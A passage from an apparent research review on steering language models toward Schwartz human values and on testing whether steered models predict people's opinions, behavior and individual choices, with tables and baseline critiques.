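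Readers also disagree with one another. In *Whose Values?*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2025) had 1,079 people rate the values in 5,211 social media posts. The average rank correlation was 0.20 between two people who had rated the same post, and 0.165 between a person and an untuned GPT-4o. These figures are not directly comparable with 0.48, because they come from ranking all 19 values within one short post, where most values are absent and small differences can change the order a lot. For eight of the values, how strongly people held the value also predicted how likely they were to see it in a post. Clara might therefore find different priorities in her advice than another reader would.

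Model judges look better when measured against the average reader. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) reports a typical error of 1.45 points between a model's ratings of posts and the human average, compared with 1.74 for an individual rater. But averaging removes individual quirks, and personalized advice is for one reader, so a judge that is accurate about the average reader may still be wrong about what that person sees.

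The human check covered only the prompt, so the correlations of 0.48 for activation steering and 0.52 for DPO adapters come only from the model judge. Poole and Jahanbakhsh left out the DPO answers because readers might have responded to changes in style rather than values. The judge could have done the same. GPT-4o wrote the advice used to train the adapters, and the smaller GPT-4o-mini rated the results, so the adapters may have learned phrases that these models associate with a value but that don't make the value clearer to a person. The Gemini experiment can't rule this out, because it used the same judge and no adapters.

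### Why DPO works here but not with survey statements

Nie and colleagues also trained DPO adapters on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, but the adapters had almost no effect on Qwen's moral judgments and moved Llama's in the wrong direction. The models were the same, so the different results probably come from the training data and the tests.

| | Poole and Jahanbakhsh | Nie and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
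| Preferred text in training | A full piece of advice that expresses the value | A one-sentence statement that opposes the value |
| Rejected text in training | Advice for the other side of the same dilemma | A one-sentence statement that affirms the value |
| Intended change | Raise the value | Lower the value |
| Test | Write advice on a new dilemma | Choose one of three verdicts on a dispute from Reddit |

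Poole and Jahanbakhsh trained their adapters to give one piece of advice rather than another, then tested them on giving advice. The test dilemmas were new, but they were generated by the same procedure as the training dilemmas and covered the same pairs of conflicting values. Nie and colleagues trained their adapters to prefer certain sentences, such as a first-person statement against ambition. That preference could affect the test only if it carried over to judging whether a stranger had behaved badly, and the test measured that judgment only by the probabilities the model assigned to three short labels.

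This explanation is an interpretation that neither study tested directly, but an early result from Poole and Jahanbakhsh supports it. When they first trained adapters on short answers, the adapters' answers were too brief and did not engage with the dilemma. They fixed this by having GPT-4o expand the training answers into full advice. DPO had copied the form of its examples along with their values, so it plausibly works best when the task has the same form as those examples.

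Other differences could matter. Lowering a value may be harder than raising it with this method, and the best results in Poole and Jahanbakhsh's study came from combining the adapters with a prompt. A clearer test would be to train adapters on both kinds of pairs and then give each adapter both tasks.

### Longer conversations and the advice people choose

Poole and Jahanbakhsh tested each answer on its own, but advice often takes several turns. Liscio and colleagues steered three models in ten-turn conversations with a simulated user who argued for the target value or the opposing one. They tracked the values by applying a classifier to the models' activations. In one test where both the prompt and the user promoted power, Llama 3.1 8B moved toward power for the first three or four turns, but by the seventh it was back on the side of universalism, its default.

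Activation steering usually held the value better, but it sometimes made the text incoherent. When the researchers steered the same model toward security, its coherence score fell from about 93 out of 100 to about 28 as it began to repeat itself. They did not test DPO, so it is unclear whether trained adapters would keep their advantage in a long conversation.

People may also not want a closer match. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) measured the values of 121 people and showed them advice from three AI advisors on eight dilemmas. One advisor recommended the option the person's values favored, for reasons based on those values. Another recommended the same option for reasons based on the competing value. The third used the person's own values to argue for the opposite option. For someone who puts caring above achievement, it might recommend skipping a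 friend's party to prepare for work, because friendships last longer if people don't overextend themselves.

Participants chose this last advisor 40% of the time, compared with 31% for the one that matched them in both ways and 29% for the one that matched only their decision. Park and colleagues suggest that people may value a different perspective if it starts from what they care about. However, the researchers inferred each person's favored option from the questionnaire, so some participants may have agreed with the "opposite" recommendation. The preference weakened when participants chose an advisor for new tasks, such as drafting a message or screening job applicants. The rate of rejecting all three also rose, from 12% when participants would only consult the advisor to 38% when it would act for them.

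Poole and Jahanbakhsh's judge rates the recommendation and the reasons together, so we can't tell from a higher correlation which of the two has moved closer to the person's values. Park and colleagues' results suggest that people who want advice care more about the reasons than about the recommendation.

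## How well do steered models predict what people think and do?

Steered models reproduce much of the known pattern of correlations between values and behavior. Their estimates of a group's average opinions are less impressive, because a constant guess might be just as accurate. There is little evidence that a value profile lets a model predict what a particular person will do.

Suppose 50 of a club's 100 members gave money to charity last year, and most of the donors rank benevolence highly. A model that simulates all 100 members matches the group's average if any 50 simulated members donate. It reproduces the correlation between benevolence and giving if most of its donors also rank benevolence highly. To predict individuals, it has to identify the 50 members who actually gave.

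### Average opinions

Kang and colleagues tested their value-injected models on 123 questions from the European Social Survey, none of them from its value questionnaire. They rescaled all answers to a range of 0 to 1 and compared each model with the people whose profile it was supposed to have. The table shows the normalized squared error.

| Model | Media and trust (5 questions) | Well-being (39) | Politics (34) | Democracy (45) | Average of the four topics |
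|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, prompt with scores and definitions | 0.079 | 0.115 | 0.281 | 0.072 | 0.137 |
| ChatGPT, same prompt | 0.222 | 0.133 | 0.106 | 0.216 | 0.169 |
| LLaMA, trained on question answering only | 0.067 | 0.069 | 0.210 | 0.052 | 0.099 |
| LLaMA, trained on both tasks | 0.061 | 0.059 | 0.139 | 0.140 | 0.099 |

Training reduced LLaMA's average error from 0.137 to 0.099, which is equivalent to reducing its typical miss from 3.7 to 3.1 points on a scale from 0 to 10. The improvement was statistically significant for three of the four topics, but on democracy the fully trained model's error was almost twice the prompted model's. ChatGPT had the lowest error on politics, but that figure excludes the 30% of politics questions it declined to answer.

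The results also depended heavily on the prompt. When Kang and colleagues told LLaMA to reason step by step, its error on politics fell from 0.573 without examples to 0.084 with five, lower than the trained model's error. But no prompt brought the average error below 0.133.

They did not compare the models with a guess that gives the same answer for every group. Always choosing the midpoint of a 0-to-10 scale gives an error of 0.09 if a group's true average is 2 or 8, and less if it is in between. Guessing the population average should do better. Even measured against individual answers, that guess would have an error of 0.0625 if the answers had a standard deviation of 2.5 points. The trained models' error of 0.099 may therefore be no better than a guess that ignores values.

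Groups often rank values so similarly that predicting the same ranking for every group is hard to beat. *Value Hierarchies across Cultures* (Schwartz and Bardi, 2001) compared average value rankings from dozens of countries, including samples of teachers and students. In 83% of the samples, the ranking correlated at 0.80 or higher with a single common ranking.

The opinion test may also have disadvantaged the trained models. If the target profiles kept the survey's reversed coding, as the published examples suggest, the test compared models that give benevolence a low priority with people who give it a high one. Kim and colleagues' experiment is clearer evidence that profiles carry some information about opinions, because adding a Schwartz profile to the prompt slightly improved predictions for US groups.

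### A behavior test with no observed behavior

Kang and colleagues also tested whether their models could predict everyday behavior. They used ValueNet, a collection of short scenarios labeled by whether each one expresses a value or goes against it. "Not wanting my kids to eat candy for breakfast", for example, counts as positive for tradition. For each of the ten values, the researchers chose 25 positive and 25 negative scenarios and asked the model whether it would behave the same way. A model's agreement ratio for a value is the share of those 50 scenarios where it agrees with a positive scenario or disagrees with a negative one.

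The test then compares this ratio with the target score for the value, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The sample profile has a score of 4.2 for tradition, which becomes 0.64, so a perfect model would give the traditional answer in 64% of the scenarios. No one checked what people with that profile do. The test assumes that a person's behavior matches their value scores exactly, and measures whether the target profile also appears in the model's answers to a different kind of question.

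By this measure, training made almost no difference. The fully trained model's average error was 0.071, compared with 0.073 for LLaMA with the longer prompt. The improvement was significant only for achievement and self-direction, and the prompted model did slightly better on benevolence, hedonism and tradition.

A model could do about as well as the trained models without reading the scenarios. Half of the scenarios are negative, so a model that always agreed would have a ratio of exactly 50% for every value. Its error would be 0.033 on the sample profile and 0.083 on the other published profile, which is more extreme. The trained models' average error of 0.071 is between the two.

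The errors for individual values suggest that the trained models' answers may have been close to this 50% pattern. A ratio of 50% corresponds to a score of 3.5 on the six-point scale. *Basic personal values in the midst of the COVID-19 pandemic in Italy* reports an average score of 5.13 for self-transcendence, with a standard deviation of 0.63. If a model always had a ratio of 50%, its expected error for these people would be

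$$\frac{(5.13-3.5)^2+0.63^2}{25}\approx 0.12$$

The same calculation gives about 0.04 for self-enhancement, which has an average of 3.32 and a standard deviation of 0.94. Reversing the coding would hardly change the calculation, because a reversed score is just as far from 3.5. In Kang and colleagues' results, the fully trained model's errors were 0.125 for benevolence and 0.094 for universalism, the two self-transcendence values, compared with 0.049 for achievement and 0.035 for power.

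If a model guessed the population average for each value, its only error would come from differences between people. In the Italian data, that error is about 0.02 for self-transcendence and 0.04 for self-enhancement. The comparison is rough because the Italian respondents are a different sample, but guessing the average would very likely have beaten both the trained and the prompted models.

### Reproducing the links between values and behavior

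Guessing the same answer for everyone can't reproduce a correlation, because a correlation depends on differences between people. Yehudai and colleagues therefore tested whether differences in a model's values correlate with differences in its behavior as they do in humans. They asked seven models, from the older Flan-T5-XXL to Qwen3-235B and GPT-OSS-120B, more than five million questions in total. They ran every value prompt 100 times.

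To simulate a population, the researchers had to decide how often to use each prompt and how to represent the roughly half of people who have no dominant value. The table shows five ways of doing this, with an invented example in which benevolence is the dominant value of 9.4% of people.

| Population | What happens to people with no dominant value | Share with the benevolence prompt | Average value-structure score |
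|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Ignored; all ten prompts have equal shares | 10% | 79.4 |
| Normalized | Left out, and the other shares grow to fill the gap | 20% | 80.9 |
| Even | Spread equally over the ten prompts | 14.7% | 81.8 |
| No priming | Simulated by the model without a value prompt | 9.4% | 82.8 |
| Model-specific | Ignored; prompts with more human-like results get larger shares | Depends on the model | 78.8 |

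The value-structure score measures how well a map of the simulated population's values fits the human map, and a perfect fit scores 100. The comparison is like the one in Rozen and colleagues' experiment, except that the researchers here also resize the model's map. All seven models produced a recognizable value circle. With the no-priming population, scores ranged from 76.8 for GPT-OSS-20B to 88.4 for Llama 3 70B. The choice of population made little difference, so most of the structure must come from how each model responds to the value prompts.

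For behavior, Yehudai and colleagues gave the models five questionnaires and calculated how each value correlated with each behavior. They then compared these correlations with those from human studies by correlating the two sets. A score of 1 means the two sets have the same pattern. The table shows the results for the no-priming population.

| Questionnaire | What it measures | Human comparison | Average score | Range across models |
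|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paired charity game | Keeping money or giving it to a partner and a good cause | 46 Israeli students | 0.78 | 0.59 to 0.88 |
| Everyday behavior | How often a person did 85 things in the past year | Adults and students in four countries | 0.73 | 0.60 to 0.79 |
| Big Five | Five broad personality traits | 246 Israeli students | 0.64 | 0.55 to 0.71 |
| Donation causes | Likelihood of giving to nine kinds of cause | 1,318 Australian and US donors | 0.45 | 0.37 to 0.50 |
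| Prosocialness | How often a person helps, shares and comforts | 585 young Italians | 0.39 | −0.04 to 0.60 |

These scores show that a sentence or two about one value can shift many other answers in roughly the right directions, but not whether the shifts are the right size. Suppose donating to charity has correlations of 0.3 with benevolence, 0.1 with security and −0.2 with power in humans, and 0.9, 0.3 and −0.6 in a model. The model's correlations are three times too strong, but it gets a perfect score because the pattern is the same. The value-structure score also misses differences in overall scale, because resizing the map removes them. A simulated population that exaggerates human patterns could therefore do well on both.

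The human figures are also uncertain, especially for the charity game, which has the highest average score but only 46 human participants. With a sample that small, an observed correlation of 0.3 is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about 0 to 0.54. Nearly all the scores in the table are statistically significant, but the significance test repeatedly samples the simulated respondents and treats the human results as exact.

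Small differences between models mean little for the same reason. Qwen3-235B had the highest average across the five questionnaires, 0.68, but scored only 0.56 with the same kind of prompt in the experiment that compared value prompts with completed questionnaires. In that experiment, prompts containing only a completed PVQ worked less well than value prompts, and three of the seven models scored below 0.2 with them. This matters for simulating real respondents, because researchers have a completed questionnaire for each respondent, and about half of the respondents have no dominant value to name.

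### Are models repeating published research?

Schwartz's theory and many of the findings that Yehudai and colleagues used for comparison are decades old, so both are probably in language models' training text. A model could therefore answer a questionnaire as the theory predicts without having learned anything else about how people behave.

The wording of the prompts makes these predictions easier. For example, the universalism prompt mentions environmental protection and the tradition prompt mentions being devout, while the donation causes include environmental and religious organizations. The everyday behavior questionnaire consists of items chosen to express particular values, so a model can get much of the pattern right by matching prompts to items with similar meanings.

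When Yehudai and colleagues used prompts that gave only the name of a value, the expected conflicts between opposing values appeared less consistently. This suggests that the models weren't only recalling the theory, since a model that had memorized the value circle should have needed only the name. But the result also fits well with the other explanation, that the models match words in the prompt to words in the items, because a prompt without a description has fewer words to match.

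A harder test would use behaviors that have no obvious connection to a value. *Behavioral Signatures of Values in Everyday Behavior in Retrospective and Real-Time Self-Reports* (Skimina, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2019) is a good starting point. It compared the values of 703 Polish people with how often they did 209 everyday things, taken from an inventory that wasn't designed with values in mind. People who valued power over others washed dishes slightly less often (correlation −0.14), and people who valued wealth read poetry less often (−0.20). If a steered model predicted such results before anyone published them, that would be much stronger evidence than reproducing familiar findings.

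Recall does little harm if researchers only want to try out a questionnaire before giving it to people, but it matters a great deal if they want to use simulated people to discover how values affect behavior, which is one of the uses Yehudai and colleagues propose.

### How closely people's behavior follows their values

A simulated population in which values strongly determined behavior would not be realistic, because the link in people is fairly loose. Bardi and Schwartz (2003), in *Values and Behavior*, found large differences between values:

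| Link with the behavior that expresses the value | Values |
|---|---|
| Strong | Stimulation, tradition |
| Moderate | Hedonism, power, universalism, self-direction |
| Marginal | Security, conformity, achievement, benevolence |

They suggest that social norms explain some of the difference. If nearly everyone feels pressure to help a sick relative, people who care little about benevolence will help too, and their behavior will be a poor guide to their values. This is a problem for single-value prompts, because a model playing someone who greatly values benevolence, or someone who greatly values power, may leave out the norms that make these two people behave alike.

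In Skimina and colleagues' data, most correlations between a value and a single behavior were weak. The strongest were for tradition, including 0.37 with following religious programs on radio or television. The caring part of benevolence had no correlation stronger than 0.15 in either direction. When the researchers combined the ten behaviors most closely related to each value, the average correlation rose to 0.32. Combining behaviors helps because chance influences on each one partly cancel out, but picking the ten strongest from the same data also makes the correlation higher than it would be in a new sample.

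A correlation of this size is useful for comparing groups but not for predicting individuals. If guessing the average has a typical error of $\sigma$, the best straight-line prediction from a value score with correlation $r$ has a typical error of

$$\sigma\sqrt{1-r^2}$$

With $r = 0.32$, the prediction error is $0.95\sigma$, so knowing the score reduces the error by only about 5%. Using several values together could reduce it further, but even a model that used them perfectly would have limited information.

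Lee, Bardi and colleagues (2022), in *Are value–behavior relations stronger than previously thought?*, found that the link between a value and behavior gets stronger as the value becomes more important to a person. Differences in how people rate a value go along with clearer differences in behavior among those who rate it highly, but hardly matter among those who care little about it. Prompts that name a dominant value make a model imitate the people for whom this link is strongest, so they are less suitable for simulating the many people who have no dominant value.

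Most of this research relies on self-reports, as do most of the human results behind Yehudai and colleagues' scores. The Big Five questionnaire measures personality, and the donation questionnaire asks what people are likely to do. Only the charity game has people make an actual choice. Self-reports can exaggerate the link between values and behavior, because people who think of themselves as generous may report both generous values and generous acts. To reduce this problem, Skimina and colleagues asked about behavior and values in separate sessions about two weeks apart. In a second study, they asked 374 people seven times a day for a week what they had just been doing. This reduces memory errors, but the answers are still self-reports.

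The difference between reporting and doing is even larger for a language model, because a simulated respondent that chooses to donate has no money to lose. Its answer to the charity game is another questionnaire response.

### More reasoning can make simulated people less varied

Researchers can use online records to see what people did without asking them. In *Context-Value-Action Architecture for Value-Driven Large Language Model Agents*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) collected 1.1 million Yelp reviews, Reddit comments and Foursquare records of visits to places, from 15,571 users. They gave GPT-4o-mini a user's past behavior and a Schwartz value profile, then asked it to write the user's next review or comment, or to choose the next place the user would visit.

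They also tested whether more reasoning about values would help. In each round of reasoning, the model proposed two more actions, scored these and its current choice by how well they satisfied the user's values, and kept the best. They then used a measurement tool called GPV to infer value scores from the simulated behavior, on a scale from −1 to 1. The table compares the spread of those scores with the spread among real users, where 100% means equal spread. The last column shows how much further from zero the simulated averages were than the real ones.

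| Rounds of reasoning | Average spread, all ten values | Spread for benevolence | Spread for security | Average shift toward the extremes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 107% | 87% | 219% | 0.007 |
| 1 | 76% | 16% | 173% | 0.058 |
| 2 | 65% | 5% | 148% | 0.084 |
| 4 | 59% | 38% | 154% | 0.079 |
| 8 | 51% | 1% | 125% | 0.091 |

With eight rounds, the average spread among simulated users was half that among real users, and the simulated users had almost identical scores for benevolence. Zhang and colleagues conclude that reasoning exaggerates the biases a model already has and turns people into stereotypes. The selection procedure probably contributes, because a moderate action that partly satisfies several values tends to lose to one that clearly expresses the strongest value, and each round gives the model another chance to replace the moderate action.

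The effect differed between values, and security, conformity and tradition still varied more among simulated users than among real ones after eight rounds. Without reasoning, the average of 107% was close to the real variation only because large errors in opposite directions offset each other. Security varied more than twice as much as it did among real users, and hedonism only a third as much. The experiment tested one way of prompting an older model, so it does not show that the built-in reasoning of newer models has the same effect.

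In a small illustration, GPT-4o played a programmer with a self-direction score of 0.9 after a long day at a desk. The programmer could go to the gym, have a late meal, go home to sleep or meet friends at a bar. When the hedonism score was 0.5 or lower, the model chose the gym in nearly all of 100 trials. At 0.6, it still chose the gym 93% of the time. Real people with these priorities would surely sometimes go home to sleep. The model seems to follow the highest value every time, whereas for people it is one influence among several.

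Zhang and colleagues also measured how often each method predicted what the particular user had done:

| Method | Star rating of a review | Attitude in a Reddit comment | Type of place visited next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past behavior only | 35% | 40% | 5% |
| Past behavior and value profile | 36% | 38% | 4% |
| The same, with four rounds of reasoning | 42% | 31% | 2% |
| Model trained on real behavior | 43% | 52% | 23% |
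| The same, with a value verifier | 47% | 53% | 32% |

Telling the model to use the value profile changed its accuracy by no more than two points. Reasoning improved the predicted star ratings but made the other two predictions worse. Training a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, on the behavior of other users produced the largest gains.

The last row is the Context-Value-Action method itself. The trained model suggests several actions, and a separate verifier chooses the one that best fits the user's situation and values. The verifier was trained on records of real behavior, so it doesn't depend on the language model's prediction of what someone with those values would do. With this method, the overall spread of values was within about 1% of the real figure. The verifier also improved accuracy, most clearly for places, although some of that gain may come from having several suggestions to choose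 from. It is also unclear how much better 47% accuracy is than a constant guess, such as giving every business five stars.

### Predicting one person's choices

A model can match the average person's choices almost perfectly and still be wrong about a large share of people. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) gave 47 people in the United States about 110 everyday dilemmas from Reddit, each with four possible actions that expressed different values. Ten unsteered language models answered the same kind of dilemmas. The researchers counted how often each person or model chose each value. The models' average choices had a correlation of 0.99 with the human average, but correlations between pairs of people ranged from −0.79 to 0.98.

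The values people reported also only partly predicted what they chose. The human averages on the PVQ had a correlation of only 0.41 with the human averages on the dilemmas. When people saw the same dilemma again later in the session with its options in a different order, they gave the same answer 69% of the time. This inconsistency limits how accurately any model can predict their choices.

Some researchers divide a model's accuracy by how consistently people repeat their own answers. *Synthetic Personalities (2026)* summarizes such scores for digital twins, which are models that use a particular person's earlier answers to predict how that person would answer new questions. Twins built from interviews scored 0.83 on a large US opinion survey. A score of 1 would mean that they predicted people's answers as well as those people's own answers from two weeks earlier did. Models given only demographic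 details scored 0.74. On economic games, where people make choices about money, the interview-based twins scored 0.66, so opinions seem easier to predict than choices.

A model can predict people's answers with high accuracy and still fail to tell people apart. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors (2025)* reports an average accuracy of 0.748 for digital twins built from detailed data about each person, compared with 0.746 for twins built from demographic details alone and 0.629 for random answers. The correlation between the twins' answers and the real people's answers was only about 0.2. Accuracy can be high despite this low correlation because people answer many questions similarly, so a twin that stays close to the average is seldom far off. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins (2026)* found the same problem with personality questionnaires. Models often stayed close to the average person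 or to their own defaults, and GPT-4 was the clearest partial exception.

Models can also make the same mistake about nearly everyone. In *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences? (2025)*, two OpenAI models received people's age, gender, education and income and predicted their choices in a series of lotteries. Both models overestimated how cautious people were, although o1-mini was closer than GPT-4o. A value profile might correct this bias for some people, but it could worsen the bias if the model exaggerates values such as security.

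None of these digital-twin and lottery studies tested what a Schwartz profile contributes by itself. Kang and colleagues tested only groups because, they said, they lacked data on individuals' values. Yet the European Social Survey, which they used, records each respondent's values and opinions. Researchers could use it to steer a model toward one respondent's profile at a time, then compare the model's predictions with the average answer and with those of a statistical formula based on the ten value scores. Beating the average would show that the profile gives the model useful information, while beating the formula would show that the model adds something the ten scores can't provide alone.

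## Does the profile hold outside the questionnaire?

A steered value usually appears in a model's answers to new survey questions, but the effect weakens and becomes less predictable as the task gets less like a survey. Transfer means the appearance of a steered value in unfamiliar tasks. The table lists the kinds of test from most to least like the questionnaire.

| Test | What it adds to a survey | Evidence on steered Schwartz values |
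|---|---|---|
| Unseen survey items | New wording | Plenty, for prompts, training and activation steering |
| Dilemmas with fixed options | A situation in which values conflict | Several experiments, with large differences between models and values |
| Free advice | The model decides what to mention | Several experiments, scored mostly by model judges |
| Long conversation | A user who replies and may disagree | A few experiments, none with real users |
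| Action with consequences | Choices that change what happens next | A few games and role-plays, with nothing real at stake |

### New survey items

Nie and colleagues ran the most direct test of transfer, because survey ratings were their only training data. They combined their value statements with differently worded instructions to make 16,000 examples, then trained one LoRA adapter per value to give that value the lowest rating. They also trained a control adapter on the same examples with all the original ratings, which helps separate the effect of lowering a value from the effect of extra training.

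On statements the models had not seen, the target value's rating fell by an average of 2.26 points for Falcon3 7B, 2.39 for Llama 3.1 8B and 2.57 for Qwen3 8B. The other values moved by only 0.31, 0.56 and 0.18 points, respectively. Hedonism fell much less when it was the target, by at most 0.58 points and not at all for Falcon3. But the test had just 54 prompts for hedonism, compared with 540 for universalism. Each statement appeared in about 27 wordings, so the 54 prompts probably covered only two statements, which is too few to show that hedonism is hard to lower.

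Value prompts also affect answers to new items. Yehudai and colleagues gave prompted models yes-or-no statements about politics, ethics and personality. Models agreed more with conservative political views when the prompt named a conservation or self-enhancement value than when it named an openness-to-change or self-transcendence value. Research on people has found the same pattern.

Success on new items is weak evidence of a wider change, because models can easily identify what a value survey measures. In *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, Song, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked seven models whether a text measured a given value or personality trait. The average F1 score was 0.69 for the 40-portrait PVQ but only 0.09 for realistic replies to users, even though human ratings had linked those replies to particular values and traits.

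### Verdicts on other people's disputes

Nie and colleagues ran a test less like a survey, using posts from AITA, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. GPT-4o labeled each post with the value at the center of the conflict and predicted the verdicts of someone who cares strongly about that value and someone who cares little about it. Two people checked this work for 290 of the posts. On a five-point scale, their ratings averaged 4.1 for the choice of value and 4.4 for the predicted verdicts.

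In one example, a poster who recently got out of debt refuses to lend a large sum to a struggling friend. The central value is security. People who give it high priority would say the poster did nothing wrong, while those who give it low priority would put helping the friend first. Lowering a model's rating for security should therefore make it more likely to blame the poster.

The score, called probability gain, measures how far the model's probabilities for the three possible verdicts move in the expected direction:

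$$\text{gain} = \sum_y w_y\left(p_y^{\text{lowered}} - p_y^{\text{control}}\right)$$

Here $p_y$ is the probability of verdict $y$. The weight $w_y$ is 1 for the verdict associated with a low priority for the value, −1 for the verdict associated with a high priority, and 0.5 for the remaining verdict. The table works through the loan dispute with invented probabilities.

| Verdict on the poster | Weight | Control model | Model with security lowered | Contribution to the gain |
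|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at fault (high priority for security) | −1 | 60% | 50% | +10 |
| At fault (low priority for security) | +1 | 30% | 38% | +8 |
| Neutral | +0.5 | 10% | 12% | +1 |

The gain is 19%, although only 10 percentage points of probability moved, because the score counts both the fall in one verdict and the rise in the others. The model's most likely verdict is still that the poster did nothing wrong.

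Seven values had enough posts for a reliable result. The actual gains, in percent, were:

| Lowered value | Posts | Falcon3 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | 500 | 12.5 | 25.6 | 8.7 |
| Achievement | 95 | 13.7 | 19.2 | 39.6 |
| Power | 243 | −0.9 | 7.4 | 5.4 |
| Security | 500 | 10.6 | 12.4 | 60.7 |
| Conformity | 500 | −3.6 | −2.4 | −3.0 |
| Benevolence | 500 | 3.5 | 9.0 | 14.0 |
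| Universalism | 500 | 3.6 | 8.2 | 14.6 |
| Average, weighted by posts | | 5.1 | 10.6 | 18.5 |

Five of the seven values transferred in all three models, and those gains are statistically significant, though most are modest. If all the probability moved directly from one verdict to its opposite, the three models' average gains would correspond to shifts of about 2.5, 5.3 and 9.3 percentage points. Qwen3's average depends heavily on security and drops to 9.5% without it, slightly below Llama's 10.2%. Raising values had a much weaker effect than lowering them.

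Nie and colleagues' DPO and activation steering, based on the same statements, produced average gains between −3.6% and 1.2%. This doesn't mean these methods transfer poorly in general. For activation steering, the researchers chose the layer where steering changed survey answers most, which may not be the best layer for judging disputes. Jin and colleagues built their steering vectors from texts about concrete situations, and steering with them had a large effect on answers to dilemmas.

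### Why conformity failed to transfer

Training lowered the survey ratings for conformity by 1.9 to 3.1 points, but the verdicts moved slightly in the wrong direction in all three models. Nie and colleagues traced the failure to the wording of the training statements. About 75% of the conformity statements contained words about constraint, such as "follow", "obey" or "respect", and only 20% contained words about action, such as "choose" or "support". Outside the conservation group, at least half of the statements contained action words.

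The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite the conformity statements as things a person actively does, and told it to keep the value and general meaning. They also made the opposite change to the statements for three values that had transferred well. For example, "Establishing my own goals in education motivates me to excel in my studies" became "Clear personal goals in education are important for maintaining motivation in my studies." They then trained new adapters and repeated the test on AITA posts. The table shows the gains before and after rewriting, in percent.

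| Value | Rewritten as | Falcon3 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformity | Actions | −3.6 → 3.6 | −2.4 → 2.8 | −3.0 → 2.0 |
| Benevolence | Attitudes | 3.5 → −0.6 | 9.0 → 1.3 | 14.0 → 10.4 |
| Universalism | Attitudes | 3.6 → −0.2 | 8.2 → 2.2 | 14.6 → −11.8 |

The gain for self-direction also fell in every model, and in Qwen3 it almost disappeared, from 8.7% to 0.3%. These results are good evidence that wording matters, because the value and the method stayed the same. They show less clearly which feature of the wording is responsible. The original conformity statements and the rewritten self-direction statement both lack action, but they also differ in other ways. The conformity statements are largely about following rules, while the self-direction statement mentions no rules and simply calls something important.

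Even after rewriting, the gains for conformity are small. The original failure depends partly on the scoring. When Nie and colleagues gave the third verdict a weight of 0 instead of 0.5, the averages hardly changed, but Falcon3's result for conformity went from −3.6% to 1.7%. The practical lesson for steering a model with survey statements is to describe what people with the value do, not only what they approve of.

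### Stated values and chosen actions

A model can judge someone else without deciding what to do itself. Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025) compared models' stated values with the actions they chose in *Mind the Value-Action Gap*. They tested default profiles, so their results show how large the mismatch can be without steering.

One study tested seven models on 56 specific values from Schwartz's theory, such as loyalty and social power, in 132 scenarios. Each scenario combined a country with a topic, such as health in Nigeria. For each value and scenario, one prompt asked the model whether it agreed with the value, and a separate prompt asked it to choose between an action that expressed the value and one that went against it. The two answers conflicted in 14% to 19% of the 7,392 cases, depending on the model.

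The models look much more different than this on the study's main score, which is an F1 score for the minority of values that a model rejects. Suppose a model rejects 20 of 100 values in its statements and chooses the opposing action for 20, with 12 values in both sets. It has 16 mismatches and a score of 2 × 12 / (20 + 20) = 0.60. If it chose the opposing action for only two values, both of which it rejected, it would have 18 mismatches but a score of 2 × 2 / (20 + 2) = 0.18.

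GPT-4o-mini scored 0.56 and GPT-3.5 scored 0.18 for much the same reason. In 1,385 of its 1,421 mismatches, GPT-3.5 rejected a value and then chose the action that expressed it. Scores also varied by country, with GPT-4o-mini's ranging from 0.67 for the United States to 0.47 for the Philippines.

Some of the mismatches are debatable. In a scenario about work in India, a model disagreed with social power but chose an action in which someone makes decisions for a team, delegates tasks and enforces deadlines. People can dislike dominating others and still do all of this as part of their job.

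Huang and colleagues found with their Reddit dilemmas that people's choices don't follow their stated values closely either. For the unsteered models, the average correlation between PVQ scores and choices was 0.32, slightly lower than for people.

Huang and colleagues also tested value prompts on 15,000 questions of this kind. They told four models either to pick the action that best fit a named value or to answer as someone who strongly held it. With the first instruction, the models picked the intended action 88.7% of the time on average. The role-playing instruction lowered a model's accuracy, averaged over the values, by up to 3.9 points, with the largest drop in Gemini 2.5 Pro.

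Huang and colleagues call this drop role-play resistance. The role-playing models still chose the intended action in at least 84% of cases on average, which matters more for steering than the drop does. These choices were probably easier than real decisions, because GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 had written each option to express a particular value.

### Free advice

A model that writes its own reply has no list of options to suggest which values are relevant. Song and colleagues approximated this situation with 104 real requests for information, opinions or advice, each with five prewritten replies. They calculated how likely eight models were to produce each reply and ranked the values by the probability of the replies that expressed them. On average, these rankings correlated at only 0.31 with those from the 40-portrait PVQ, whereas two versions of the PVQ correlated at 0.74 with each other.

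When people took the PVQ and rated the same replies, their profiles helped predict which replies they found similar to their own thinking, so the replies are not simply a poor measure of values.

Song and colleagues then gave the models demographic personas, such as an older person or someone on the political left, and compared the resulting changes with the differences between real groups in the European Social Survey. The average cosine similarity was 0.60 for PVQ answers but −0.03, or almost no relation, for replies to users. A persona can therefore produce human-like questionnaire answers without a matching change in the model's replies.

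Naming a value directly probably works better than naming a demographic group. Abbo and Belpaeme's value prompts worked in everyday dialogue, and Poole and Jahanbakhsh's adapters worked in full pieces of advice, although the adapters were also trained on advice. Nie and colleagues have not tested their survey-trained models on free-form advice.

*Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (Rakshit, Zhang and Shen, 2026) tested whether reasoning before answering brings a model's advice closer to its stated values. For each of 4,941 requests for advice, a model marked each of Schwartz's ten values as one the advice should encourage, discourage or stay neutral on. It then wrote the advice twice, once directly and once after four steps of reasoning. A model judge identified the values in the advice, and the paper compared these with the stated ones.

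The score is the average of three F1 scores, one each for encouraged, neutral and discouraged values. Random answers would score about 0.30. The table shows the results for 500 of the requests.

| Model | Direct advice | Advice after reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.453 | 0.415 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.477 | 0.432 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.442 | 0.399 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.477 | 0.498 |

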